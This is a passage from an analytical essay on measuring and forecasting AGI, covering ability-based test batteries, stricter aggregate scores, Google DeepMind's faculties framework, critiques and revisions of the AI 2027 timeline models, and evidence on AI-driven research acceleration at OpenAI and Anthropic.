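### Human abilities as the parts of a machine

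Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how scores vary among people. People who do well on pattern puzzles tend to do well on many other mental tasks, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that this need not hold for AI. A model may solve the puzzles by a method that doesn't help with other tasks.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* calls the missing evidence measurement invariance, meaning that a test measures the same property in people and machines and that a given score means the same for both. Decades of results from people cannot establish this for machines. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a study that ranked language models by their scores on human psychometric tests and compared this with a ranking by their behaviour on matching tasks. The two rankings did not agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. Attitude questionnaires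 are easier to answer misleadingly than a mathematics test, so the study is only indirect evidence about the AGI score, but it does show that a test with a good record in people can fail badly with models.

The forum post *A bad definition of AGI* objects to how the tests treat a system's parts. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to cover a weakness, such as a long context window that stands in for long-term storage or a search tool that stands in for reliable recall. But they let GPT-5 reason in text before answering, which could equally count as using its strength in writing to cover a weakness in logic. The post also describes a hypothetical mind made of four separate parts that think well only in combination. This mind would fail a test that switched off one part, even if the whole were as capable as a person.

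Testing a model without tools is still useful for diagnosis, because it can reveal a reliance on search that will fail when the answer depends on a private conversation that no database contains. Excluding tools is harder to defend as part of a definition of AGI, because a system that reliably did everything an educated adult can do would be general in any ordinary sense, whether it kept its memories in weights or in files.

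### When one strength hides another weakness

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a high total score can hide a serious gap. A system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. It uses the generalised mean of the ability scores s₁ to s₁₀, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

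M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

At p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. For two scores of 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 50%, the geometric mean (the limit as p approaches 0) is 30%, and the harmonic mean (p = −1) is 18%. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1 and gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

An improvement that adds little to the ordinary average can look important under the stricter measure. Fourati simulated raising GPT-5's storage score from 0% to 30%. This adds only three points to the ordinary average, but by Fourati's formula it raises the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

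That jump partly reflects an arbitrary choice. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Using one billionth instead would lower GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 8%, although its abilities would be the same. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. The match was probably a coincidence, because a system with nine perfect abilities and no storage would get only about 38% on Fourati's measure but might solve nearly every ARC puzzle.

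Fourati is right that an average can hide a serious weakness, but a single stricter number doesn't show why a score is low. Reporting all ten scores shows both the weakness and the reason for the low score, though it doesn't provide a simple headline.

### Google DeepMind's alternative

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework Google DeepMind published in March 2026, also lists ten abilities, called faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. The framework reports a profile across the faculties and gives no total score.

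They propose to test a system in three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks stay private, vary in format and difficulty, and undergo an independent audit.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, evaluators work out what percentage of the people the system outperformed, along with the uncertainty.

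This approach answers several objections to the AGI score. It reports abilities separately, so a system that outperforms 99% of people at reasoning and 3% at learning gets both results instead of an average. It also compares systems directly with people, whereas many of Hendrycks and colleagues' pass marks are fixed benchmark scores. Burnell and colleagues test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts, which may also be hard to separate. They measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

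Testing whole systems raises the problem of harnesses again. If a system can search the web during a history test, the test measures how well it searches, not what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving the human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fair but does not isolate the faculty being tested.

Beating the median person in all ten faculties is also a high bar. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would manage it (0.5^10). Abilities tend to go together in people, so the share is larger, but many capable adults would still fall short in at least one faculty. An AGI score of 100% is similarly demanding because it requires mastery of every ability on the list, which most graduates don't have.

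The framework's main drawback is that nobody can fully apply it yet. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and the three profiles they publish describe hypothetical systems. They also say researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to performance in real work. The framework is a careful plan for measurement, but it lacks the remedies and dates a roadmap would need.

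### Bouchard's opposite conclusion

The writer Yarrow Bouchard starts from a similar list and concludes that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years. Bouchard names six unsolved problems: planning a task that contains nested smaller tasks, continual learning, learning from video, learning from few examples, generalising to new situations, and reliability. The AGI score includes counterparts to most of these, but it gives planning only one point and has no test of how many examples a system needed during training.

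Khoja and Hiscott think one gap needs a breakthrough and the rest need engineering, whereas Bouchard regards all six as problems of basic science on which language models have made no progress. Bouchard argues that nobody can predict when such problems will be solved, and that extending a trend is no substitute for explaining its cause. Bouchard also doubts that reliability will improve smoothly, because self-driving cars seemed nearly ready for years while the last errors proved very hard to remove.

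A list of gaps alone cannot show how soon AGI will arrive. Demis Hassabis names several of the same gaps as Bouchard, yet Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* quotes Hassabis as saying in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years".

Bouchard's claim of no progress could be tested, and it has proved wrong for generalisation. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* treated that score as part of the evidence against AGI in the very near term. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* proposed a fair test, in which a high score on ARC-AGI-2 would show incremental progress and several more years without one would show slow progress. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% about 18 months after o3's 3%. The second post is right that even 100% would not prove a system to be AGI, but the result is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of progress. Models can also complete longer tasks than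 before, which is similar evidence about planning and reliability.

Bouchard's uncertainty about the remedy also supports a wide range of dates, including some early ones. If nobody can tell whether a problem will take 30 years or 120 to solve, there is little basis for being confident that it won't take eight.

This reply is weaker for continual learning and learning from few examples. Current models still train on far more text than any person could read, and there is little evidence that they can retain what they learn while in use. If solving either problem requires a paradigm shift, Bouchard's dates will look more plausible than Khoja's, even if the other scores rise quickly.

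## Adding up the time for each gap: the AI 2027 forecast

Khoja gave a single date for closing all seven gaps. Forecasters can also estimate how long each gap will take to close and add up the times to get a date.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used part of this approach in "Situational Awareness", a series of essays from June 2024. He argued that handicaps kept models from using all their ability, and that developers could remove these handicaps, which he called "unhobbling". Three important handicaps remained: models couldn't learn the background to a job as a new employee does, couldn't think about one problem for days or weeks, and couldn't use a computer the way a person does. He expected larger models without these handicaps to work like remote employees by about 2027. In mid-2026 *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* graded his related claim, that models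 would do the work of AI researchers and engineers by 2027, as still open. Coding agents had become strong, but nobody had shown an AI doing research from start to finish on its own.

Aschenbrenner didn't estimate how long each handicap would take to remove. The team behind AI 2027 did attempt such estimates.

### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. The scenario describes month by month how a company automates coding in early 2027 and builds superintelligence within the year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the models behind the date for automated coding.

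AI 2027 forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does. The company must be able to run 30 of these agents for each of its human research engineers using 5% of its computing power, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

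Their simpler model extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the task length they think a superhuman coder must handle. Lifland gave more weight to the other model, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. He and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, about what they thought the best person could achieve in eight hours per task. The best AI system at the time scored roughly 0.6.

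A model at that level could still be useless on a company's real code, because RE-Bench tasks are small and come with a program that scores every attempt. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore listed the gaps that would remain. They and forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. The table gives their medians, with Lifland's 80% ranges in brackets.

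| Gap | What the AI must now do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete month-long coding projects that come with tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work with more than 500,000 lines of code | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
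| Specialisation | Do the exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this with 30 times the agents at 30 times the speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknown gaps | Overcome whatever else stands in the way | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation draws a time for each gap from its distribution, adds the times together and repeats this thousands of times. The draws are correlated, since slow progress on one gap probably means slow progress on the others. Most of the distributions have long right tails. For example, Lifland's median for feedback loops is six months, but his range implies a mean of about 21 months. Simulated totals are therefore often much longer than the sum of the medians.

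### Gaps in sequence and in parallel

Lifland and Jurkovic added up the times for each gap, which is correct only if one gap must be closed before progress on the next can begin. To justify this, they defined each milestone as everything in the previous one plus something harder, so the milestones can only be reached in order.

The definition makes the addition valid, but it requires a forecaster to estimate the time between milestones rather than the full time needed to close each gap. Suppose researchers work on three gaps at once and close them after 6, 9 and 12 months. The times to add are 6, 3 and 3 months, for a total of 12. A forecaster who adds the full time for each gap gets 27 months.

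Lifland tried to avoid this mistake. He first estimated six months for engineering complexity, then halved it because models would learn to handle larger codebases faster if nothing else about the tasks was getting harder. For feedback loops, he assumed that an AI able to do huge coding projects would already have closed 50–90% of the gap. Both adjustments are reasonable, but he had no data on how much the gaps overlap, which heavily affects the total.

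### Unknown gaps and faster research

To allow for gaps missing from the list, Lifland added 5.5 months, or 13% of his sum. According to an objection in *Comments on AI 2027*, people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover more gaps after closing the ones they listed. For instance, researchers once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess. Someone replying in the same discussion accepted the warning but argued that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding. Lifland's median allowance is slightly shorter than the six months he estimated for feedback loops, so it would not fully cover another gap of that size.

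Faster research makes the forecast date earlier. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI would speed up only the algorithmic half. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic research 8.5 times as fast, which makes overall progress (8.5 + 1) / 2 = 4.75 times as fast. In the original model, the speed-up grows exponentially as the AI crosses the gaps. With Lifland's median values, progress that would take 42.5 months at the 2024 rate takes about 22 months.

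Lifland's median for RE-Bench saturation was around early 2027, and adding 22 months gives late 2028. The full simulation gave a median of December 2028, with an 80% range from December 2025 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. After considering factors outside the model, Lifland moved his median to 2030, Jurkovic to 2028 and FutureSearch to 2033. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains that FutureSearch makes such adjustments because forecasting inside a model makes it hard to consider everything that could cause delay.

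The scenario used 2027 because it was among the most likely single years in every model. The median can still be later, because the distributions rise quickly to a peak and then decline slowly over decades.

### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

The most thorough criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, concentrated on how the models extend METR's trend. Lifland gave 45% probability to a "superexponential" curve, and Jurkovic gave it 40%. On this curve each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time for n doublings is

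4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months in total. Starting from March 2025, the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in December 2028.

The starting level doesn't appear in the formula, so it has almost no effect on when the curve rises sharply. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about ten working years on METR's tasks. The table shows how long it takes to reach that horizon from three starting points, before allowing for faster research or lower costs.

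| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes (the actual estimate) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 26.1 | 117 months | 42 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, lowering the starting point by a factor of 60 billion delays the predicted arrival by only eight months. A Reddit user ran the AI 2027 simulation starting from 15 nanoseconds and still got a peak in 2026, although the median moved to 2035 because other runs used different curves. Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting point that far should also lower the probability of the accelerating curve. That is a fair defence of his beliefs at the time, but the original model did not include this rule.

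The result also depends heavily on how much shorter each doubling time is than the last. The limit is the first doubling time divided by this reduction, so a 5% reduction gives 90 months and a 15% reduction gives 30. Lifland and Jurkovic fixed the reduction at 10% in every run.

A curve that eventually reaches infinity can still be useful over a short range. One argument for acceleration is that a person who can manage a project for a year may need few new skills to manage one for two years, while someone used to one-hour jobs may need many to handle a week. titotal doubted that this applies to language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. He also pointed out that on this curve models go from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, even though computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time and AI's help with research is counted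 separately. His objection is convincing at those lengths but matters less for tasks of a few weeks.

For the same reason, the error affects the gaps model less. Its time-horizon step covers about five doublings, the first of which takes three months. The five take 15 months at a constant pace, and a little over 12 if each takes 10% less time than the one before. The choice of curve therefore changes this step by about three months, compared with three years for the simpler model's date.

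### Judgement in the place of data

titotal found a different problem with the first step of the gaps model. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and concluded that models would saturate the benchmark in 2026. The simulation never used that curve. It drew saturation dates from ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves, which for Lifland ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The report listed these ranges, so titotal withdrew an accusation of falsehood, but he still thought readers would believe that the fitted curve drove the result.

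Even the curve depended on a guess by Lifland and Jurkovic that scores would level off at 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the best fit levelled off near the scores that models had already reached. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, correctly replied that a ceiling of about 0.5 makes no sense, because known solutions score 1.0. But the exchange shows that the data could not determine when the benchmark would be saturated, so the estimate was mostly judgement.

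A widely shared graph of the forecast had simpler errors. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest AI models. Its caption gave 15% as the amount by which each doubling got easier, while the forecasting model used 10%. Lifland agreed that the graph's line didn't represent the forecasting model's typical path.

Better data would not have shown which curve the trend follows. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and both fit about equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it. Their predictions for when superhuman coders would arrive ranged from within a year to never.

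In their reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo promised corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They also called their model the "least bad" available and defended using intuition where data were lacking. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* partly sides with them, arguing that titotal demanded too close a match with past data throughout. Forecasters can't avoid judgement on a question like this, but running thousands of simulations made that judgement look like measurement.

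### Revisions in both directions

Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025. The largest change, to the models' structure, took better account of diminishing returns to research. It added eight months to the gaps model's forecast and 13 to the simpler model's. He also treated the rate of acceleration as uncertain and allowed acceleration to begin at longer time horizons. His median from the gaps model moved from December 2028 to March 2030.

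In December 2025 the group replaced both models with a single one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model, in significant part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The target also changed to a somewhat weaker milestone, the "automated coder", which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

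Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median back from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the shift came from METR's longer task suite and newer models, which both pointed to faster doubling. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change accounts for more than six months, about a third of his total shift.

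The remaining difference between the two men also comes largely from intuition. A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog attributes it partly to a "pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents is leading.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to make a forecast with fewer assumptions. His model has eight adjustable numbers, while by titotal's count the simpler AI 2027 model had nine and the gaps model about five more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses deliberately conservative assumptions and gives a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research and development. This date doesn't contradict Kokotajlo's or Lifland's earlier ones, because AI research and development is a broader target than coding. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model,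 so it isn't independent support for their forecasts.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded much of the case against relying on time horizons. It was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and different assumptions about acceleration gave vastly different dates. The group added two other ways to set the date. One extends the growth of AI companies' revenue. The other extends "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If uplift is u today and an automated coder requires U, and if the quantity u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

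d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. Using his lower bound of 1.04 for u, the present uplift, gives 44 months, or spring 2030. The formula avoids infinite time horizons, but uncertainty about the starting value can still change the forecast by two years.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the inputs and all three methods use the same model of computing power and research. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

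### How the predictions did

The AI 2027 team deserves credit for making testable predictions and then checking them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
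| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion for OpenAI |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| 80% time horizon on the model's central path | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| 80% time horizon on the misdrawn graph | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The last two rows are based on the same measurements. The error in the graph was enough to turn a forecast that was on schedule into one that was about 50% too fast. The choice of average also matters. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, and averaging all 15 directly gives 75% instead of 65%.

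Progress in research speed-ups fell behind the forecast for a different reason. The AI Futures Project later judged that its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025 had been too high, and that the field reached about that level only in late 2025. The team had poor data on current speed-ups when it wrote AI 2027, and METR had not yet published its study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The high starting estimate made the later predictions too early, even where progress since then had been fast.

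The August 2026 update raised the overall pace to 70–90%. Some of the rise may come from the team dropping its predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including SWE-bench, where the result was poor. The scenario did well on coding automation in early 2026 and on Chinese models being about six months behind. It did badly on China's government, which it had expected to bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, and on public attention to AI, which the team considers its largest error.

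According to the February grading, a central path from the original model reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of this month, December 2026. In METR's November results, the longest time horizon was about one working week at 50% success, and the 80% horizon has usually been several times shorter. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since the forecast, but the model's path now looks much too fast on this measure, although it was exactly on schedule in February.

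### The gap that looks too small

The time needed to close the feedback loops gap may turn out to be the forecast's most serious underestimate. Lifland estimated that an AI would take six months to go from handling projects with tests to handling projects with only a vague description, and Jurkovic estimated three. Lifland noted at the time that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while its effects on real work had been smaller than he expected.

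The same contrast continued in 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of the year AI will succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks that would take a person years or decades. Yet its author put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%. METR's November results showed that models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. FutureSearch's estimate of 18 months for this gap now looks more realistic than Lifland's estimate of six.

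Nobody can yet check those estimates, because the period estimated for feedback loops begins only when an AI can reliably complete month-long projects on very large codebases with tests. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that no existing benchmark could show when each gap had closed. Until someone builds one, forecasters can keep revising the total without learning which of the seven estimates was wrong.

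## Dated milestones: OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher

Much scientific research lacks the tests that make software easy to check. A researcher has to think of something new and decide whether it deserves months of work, long before the results are known. Most of the experts AISI interviewed in 2025 called the lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming of language models. In October of that year, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

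### Original results in mathematics

AI has since made its most striking original contributions in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

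djbinder found no evidence that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can come from a long search without much insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It had resisted every known method for generations, so the proof presumably took new ideas. The complaint that AI only recycles old ideas is out of date, at least in mathematics.

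But people had posed these problems, and everyone agreed on what would count as a solution. A system can therefore make many attempts and keep any that pass a check. If each attempt has a probability q of being a correct proof, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^N

With q at only 0.1%, 5,000 attempts succeed 99.3% of the time, and a program that checks proofs can pick out the right one.

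No such program exists for research directions. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 directions, of which ten are good, and a judge assesses each one correctly 60% of the time. The judge approves six of the good directions and 396 of the bad ones. Only 1.5% of the approved directions are good, barely better than the 1% expected from picking at random. Trying out each one may take weeks of computing. Producing more ideas doesn't help much until the judge improves.

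A judge of that quality is realistic. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to rate proposals for AI safety research and built a test from 92 pairs on which the researchers tended to agree. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, its true rate could be from about 50% to 70%. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect standard, since experts can share a mistaken taste.

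According to an online summary titled *METR*, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to think of, test and implement those insights. But Mythos Preview was poor at telling good ideas from bad ones, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

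### What "intern" meant

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its first goal, a research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified problems, some of which would take an experienced person several days.

Part of this definition existed before the result. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the goal as an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks of a few days. The current definition keeps the task length but replaces "autonomous" with "under human direction". This may only be a change of wording, because human interns also work under direction. It still affects the verdict, since agents succeed much more often when somebody corrects them.

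The definition also doesn't specify a success rate, a fixed set of tasks or a limit on help. A system that finished one in ten three-day tasks after several corrections could meet it, as could a system that finished nine in ten without help. As Gear Live (2026) pointed out, OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment.

OpenAI's plan has dates and an order, two of the six parts of a complete roadmap, but no test that an outsider could have applied in September.

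### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI studied the tasks that its staff gave to coding agents, using an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention.

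OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In seven months, the agents became more successful at four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had been at tasks half as long. But the tasks in the table are still much shorter than a few days. If the odds of success keep falling at the October rate each time a task doubles in length, agents would finish about 17% of three-day tasks (24 working hours) without help. By the same calculation, they would succeed half the time on tasks that take a little over two hours. In METR's November results, they succeed half the time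 on tasks that take about a working week.

Success also depended on the kind of work, with an estimated rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the lower figure as a 75% failure rate, which is probably too harsh because an agent that needed one small correction would not count as having finished alone.

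OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible for tasks that take a few hours, and for some longer tasks if a person guides the system. The published figures provide little evidence that the system can competently do work that takes a researcher several days.

### What the classifier left out

The classifier could score only tasks whose outcomes it could determine. OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes from its September graphs, along with any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

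These exclusions could change the result a great deal. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and 36 of those succeed. The reported success rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 36%, if the other 40 tasks all failed, to 76%, if they all succeeded. The tasks with unclear outcomes probably also include many that are hard to check, such as deciding whether an experiment was worth running, so the method provides the least information about the weakness an automated researcher would have to overcome.

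OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Staff said agents were especially good at fixing technical problems. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions for researchers, and one team stopped holding them. Fixing these problems removes real delays, but an agent can do it without having any research ideas.

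OpenAI classified its agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of their output. Measuring by output slightly understates their part in planning, because a decision may take one paragraph and the resulting code thousands of lines. OpenAI also reports that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, which is better evidence of who does the planning.

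### From more work to faster progress

The best-known number in the September post is that agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI measured this effort as running time, using an eight-hour day, so the figure comes to about 25 agent-hours for each human workday, or roughly one agent per person running day and night. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output, but running time does not measure output, because a night an agent spends repeating the same mistake counts as much as a night spent finding a better training method.

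Spending has the same limitation. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth consumed more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power had grown significantly.

Even a large gain in one part of research can have a small effect on the whole. If agents make a fraction f of the work k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

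1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If coding and running experiments take 60% of a project's time and become ten times as fast, the whole project goes 2.2 times as fast. The remaining work, such as choosing questions and interpreting results, then takes 87% of the time. Even if coding and experiments took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

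Other companies' figures need similar care. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises staff surveys because an employee who reports being four times as productive may mean several different things. The author also understands the AI Futures Project's model to need about an eightfold speed-up in labour for AI progress to double.

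A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than usage figures, but the study covers only one task, whose result can be timed. It also compares only the two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

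### Judgement tasks at METR

METR tested judgement more directly in its November 2026 update, which also extended its time-horizon measurements. Models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

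Designing an evaluation is a good test of a researcher because the designer has to choose a question worth asking, foresee how a model might cheat, and make sure the score measures what it is supposed to. METR's staff design evaluations for a living, so they can recognise a good design, though they may prefer designs that resemble their own.

METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if a design can pass without offering anything METR's staff would use. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, which would make it hard to extrapolate to 2028.

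Tests of single models show the same contrast. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) combined scores on 212 benchmarks with a few tasks of its own, including one in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Two months later, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because Mythos 5.2 did well in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain.

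### Acceleration at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on a whole company is METR's study of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

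The estimate rests largely on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later growth look too fast. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

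METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR felt able to rule out growth in training compute as the cause. The 80% figure is much less certain than the growth in the scores, because nobody can observe Anthropic working without AI over the same period.

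Readers also have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR accepted no payment but did accept free use of Anthropic's models. Still, the assessment gave outsiders a chance to contradict the company, unlike OpenAI's self-assessment in September.

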